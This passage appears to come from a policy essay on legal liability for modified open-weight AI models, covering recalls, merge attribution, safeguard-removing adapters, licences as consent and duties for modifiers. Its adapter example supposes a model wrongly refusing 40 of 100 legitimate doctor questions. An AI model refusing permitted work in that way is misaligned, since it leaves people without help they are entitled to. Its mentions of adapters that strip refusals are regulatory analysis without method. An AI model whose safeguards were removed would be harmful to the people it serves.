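A press manufacturer can write to its customers and repair or replace what it sold. But when a website removes a model, everyone who has already downloaded it keeps a working copy and can pass it on. The US government could make COBB Tuning update engine tuners that customers had already bought, but a developer usually has no connection to a downloaded model through which to send an update.

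Removing a model early can still prevent new downloads. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If an authority needs three months to establish that a model is dangerous, most people who wanted it will already have downloaded it.

Large sites are therefore important despite their limits. In 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces* described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that the AI Act barely considers such platforms, although they could be crucial for monitoring risks and sharing information. For example, a platform could put a warning on a faulty model and all its recorded descendants. It would miss descendants with no recorded parent unless it also compared weights.

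Withdrawing training data is no more effective. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, which had been circulating under a permissive licence, but this did not undo the training of models that had already used the dataset. A settlement can sometimes provide a remedy where a recall can't. Anthropic, for example, settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to Jewitt and colleagues. But this works only against a defendant that a court can identify and that can pay.

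### Whose change caused the fault?

When two workshops modify a machine, engineers can usually see that one fitted the drive and the other the brake. Changes to a model are harder to tell apart because later training adjusts the same numbers as earlier training. Many people also merge models by averaging their weights, so the result derives from several models.

The proportions of a merge are sometimes recoverable. If x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from the parent models, and y is the sample from the same positions in the merged model, then approximately

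y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

where the α values are the parents' shares and add up to one. The parents usually descend from the same original, so their samples look almost identical and a direct calculation gives unreliable results. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the original, x₀, from each sample and compare only what each parent's training added:

y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

For one merge with a published recipe, this gave shares within 0.011 of the true values.

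However, a parent model's share of the weights is a poor measure of its responsibility for harm. If a merged model is 80% a translation model and 20% a model with weakened safeguards, the smaller part may be the only cause of a harmful answer. Comparing the altered model with the original, as Hacker and Holweg propose, is more informative. If three parties modified a model in turn, investigators would need the original and the result of each change, four versions in total.

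Even then, they would learn only when the fault first appeared. Suppose the first modifier slightly weakens the safeguards, the second teaches the model chemistry, and a dangerous answer appears only after the second change but might not have appeared without the first. Testing this requires a version with only the chemistry training, which may not exist. The second modifier could create one by repeating the training on the original model, if the training data still exists. Product liability law doesn't require the victim to resolve this question, but the firms still have to divide the compensation among themselves.

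### An adapter as an aftermarket part

An adapter resembles a car part in that its maker doesn't supply the rest of the product, the customer installs it, and it may work only with certain models. This suggests that the publisher's duties would be limited to answering for the adapter's effects and naming the models it had tested.

Aviation rules show how to assess such a part. According to Williams and colleagues, anyone who modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification's effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Minor changes get lighter treatment, and very extensive ones can require a new certificate for the aircraft. An adapter likewise needs testing together with the original model. But users can load several adapters at once. Ten adapters form 45 possible pairs, and the publishers are unlikely to have tested any of those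 pairs.

A rule like the US ban on defeat devices could prohibit adapters with "a principal effect" of disabling a model's safeguards. It would cover an adapter that its publisher advertises as removing all refusals, but not one that improves Finnish translation and doesn't affect the safeguards.

Adapters with both good and bad uses are harder to classify. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 clearly harmful test requests, but also wrongly refuses 40 of 100 legitimate questions from doctors. An adapter cuts the wrong refusals to 5, and refusals of harmful requests drop to 85. The loss of protection looks like a side effect. If refusals of harmful requests dropped to 10, the loss would look like a second principal effect, however useful the adapter was to doctors. Someone would have to set a limit between 85 and 10 and choose the test requests.

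Regulators had an easier task with vehicles, because emissions controls are mostly separate parts and the law sets limits in milligrams per mile. A model's safeguards may be stored in the same weights as its skills, and no authority has certified how often it must refuse. The test would also miss an adapter that leaves the safeguards alone but makes the model much better at finding security flaws, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers.

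The rule works best where the output is illegal whatever the reason for making it. Williams and colleagues mention a UK bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. For other adapters, the EPA's "reasonable basis" policy may be the more useful precedent. Under such a policy, a publisher who had tested the model with and without the adapter before release and kept the results would normally be safe from enforcement. Automated tests could make this affordable, but someone would need to maintain a good set of them.

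Enforcement would probably be weaker for model weights than for vehicles. The government found makers of engine tunes through their sales, but the publisher of a free adapter may have no sales records, no company and no known address.

### Full weights as a remanufactured product

A modifier who publishes a complete set of altered weights resembles a firm that rebuilds old scanners and sells them under its own name. Users get everything in one file and may never look at the original. Applied here, the rules for refurbished medical devices would make the modifier responsible for the whole product, which would give an injured person one obvious party to contact.

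A refurbisher can take a scanner apart, measure the components and restore them to a known standard, but a person who fine-tunes a model can't inspect its weights in the same way and usually has no specification to restore it to. The refurbisher also has to repeat the work for each machine, which limits how many it can sell, whereas the publisher of a model does the work once and can supply any number of copies.

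The two comparisons can also lead to different duties for the same change, since a modifier can publish an adapter alone or merged into the full weights. If the law imposed light duties on adapters and full duties on complete models, modifiers would publish adapters. The duties should therefore depend on how the altered model behaves and what its publisher promises. The file format should affect only practical matters, such as which documents to attach.

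Quantised copies need their own category. Their publishers normally want to preserve the model's behaviour, much as an importer who repackages a medical device leaves the device itself unchanged. A short test showing that the copy still behaves like the original might be enough.

### Handover documents for models

A model developer could write a handover document like the one for an incomplete truck, with statements such as these:

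- The model will keep its tested safeguards if nobody changes the weights or removes the accompanying filters.
- After fine-tuning, the modifier can rely on the developer's assessment of certain risks if the altered model passes a specified set of tests.
- The developer makes no promise about medical advice, because it has not assessed that use.

The second statement is the most useful and the hardest to write. A truck builder can calculate whether the centre of gravity is still low enough, but no comparable formula exists for fine-tuning. The conditions would therefore have to rely on tests of the finished model, and tests can miss faults they were not designed to find.

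Williams and colleagues propose something similar, in which the original developer would prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a given use, and leave a "buffer" for likely modifications. A modifier could then show that the altered model stays within that buffer. A cautious developer, like a cautious truck maker, might promise too little for this to help.

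The shrinking model cards suggest that such documents would disappear within a few generations if including them were optional. They don't show that a legal duty would fail, because most model cards are voluntary, whereas the law requires truck builders to pass on their documents. A platform could also automatically copy the parent model's document to each new upload, but only if the publisher names the parent or the platform can detect it.

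The documents would also need updates. Meyers and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't require developers of ordinary general-purpose models to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on them. If the developer discovers a fault a month after release, a modifier may keep relying on the old document.

### Does an open licence count as consent?

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, a manufacturer can't escape liability by blaming a substantial modification that it "authorises or consents to". The MIT licence, one of the most common on Hugging Face, lets anyone modify and sell what it covers. No court has yet decided whether such a licence counts as consent, because the directive is only now taking effect.

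The question matters for companies that publish weights as part of their business, because the directive excludes volunteers' free software. There may be disputes over whether a company's free release is commercial, for example if the company mainly hopes to sell computing services to users.

The definition of the manufacturer's control supports treating the licence as consent, because it expressly includes authorising "substantial modifications" and doesn't require the manufacturer to know about each one. A company that invites everyone to build on its model, and gains customers as a result, has done more than tolerate the changes. Article 15 prevents it from using a licence disclaimer to avoid liability to an injured person.

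Under an open licence, a developer agrees not to sue people for copyright infringement when they copy or change its work, but it doesn't approve any particular change as safe. A press manufacturer can examine a faster drive before agreeing to it, whereas a developer that has published its weights can't inspect or stop later changes and may never hear of them. It is therefore odd to describe those changes as within the developer's control.

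Treating the licence as consent would also undermine Article 8(2), the rule written for modifiers. Almost every change to a model under the MIT licence would then fall within the original developer's control, so the rule would hardly ever apply. A modifier could still count as a manufacturer by putting its own name on the model. The table shows the likely results when a change makes a company's safe model dangerous.

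| Who made the change | If the licence is consent | If the licence is not consent |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that sells the altered model | Original developer; also the firm, if it presents itself as the manufacturer | The firm |
| A hobbyist who gives it away | Original developer | Probably nobody under the directive |

The hobbyist's case is the best argument for finding that the developer consented to the change, because otherwise the injured person may get nothing. But the developer would then be liable for harm caused by the changes of an unlimited number of strangers. It could respond by keeping its weights private, or by using a licence that forbids risky changes, which would make consent to those changes hard to prove. A later modifier might see only a permissive label that someone else had wrongly attached, but that label shouldn't count as the developer's consent, since only the developer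 can give it.

The narrower reading seems better. Under it, a court could find consent if the developer had approved a specific change or recommended a method for a defined purpose, such as adapting the model to medical questions, but not merely because the developer had used an open licence. The Court of Justice may disagree, since the directive's wording allows both readings.

A developer that wins this argument can still lose the case if the court finds the original model defective given foreseeable fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg add that a developer may be liable under general tort law for failing to guard against or warn about foreseeable alterations. They cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court wrote that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. It is unclear how far this applies to models, because there may be no known way to make safeguards permanent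 while keeping the weights open.

### Duties for modifiers, developers or neither

The GovAI paper by Williams and colleagues compares three policies for modifiers, whom it calls downstream developers.

| Policy | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | Registration, testing, updated documents, incident reports | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Very many people, some without enough information about the original model |
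| Duties on original developers | Testing likely changes, limiting fine-tuning, checking customers | Fewer and usually richer firms | They can't predict every change |
| No new duties | Voluntary guidance, clearer negligence law | Little extra burden | Weak incentives, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

The second policy suits models that stay on the developer's computers. A developer that offers fine-tuning as an online service can check customers, watch for prohibited training and cut off access. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. For open-weight models, the developer has to meet its duties before release, mainly by testing what others could do to the model and deciding whether to publish it. If the duties fall only on original developers, a company might also evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent company may not do.

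Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and, where governments regulate original developers, a duty to consider likely modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only if serious risks remained, and they suggest asking:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. If so, has the modifier knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

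A modifier caught by the second or third question would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that new safeguards dealt with it. Unlike the Commission's one-third threshold, this test can catch someone who deliberately removes safeguards using very little computing power. It is weaker against accidents, because a modifier may damage the safeguards without knowing or suspecting it. A person who removes safeguards to commit a crime is also unlikely to register.

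### The burden on harmless work

One argument against broad duties on modifiers is that most of them do useful work that the original developers often lack the time or specialist knowledge to do. They adapt models to one language or profession, or make them small enough to run on a laptop. Some also improve safety, for example by finding weaknesses and testing fixes.

Compliance costs are hardest on small developers, so broad duties could drive them out and leave the work to a few large companies. Williams and colleagues also fear that assessments would get worse, because there are too few experts to write thousands of safety cases and too few officials to read them. Honest modifiers would then spend money on safety cases that nobody checks and that protect few people.

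Exempting everyone who is not a company would avoid most of this burden but leave a large gap, since independent developers' share of Hugging Face downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. An exemption for models with few downloads would be easier to defend, because a flaw in a popular model can accidentally affect many more people. That reasoning does not apply to deliberate misuse, for which a single copy of an obscure model can be enough.
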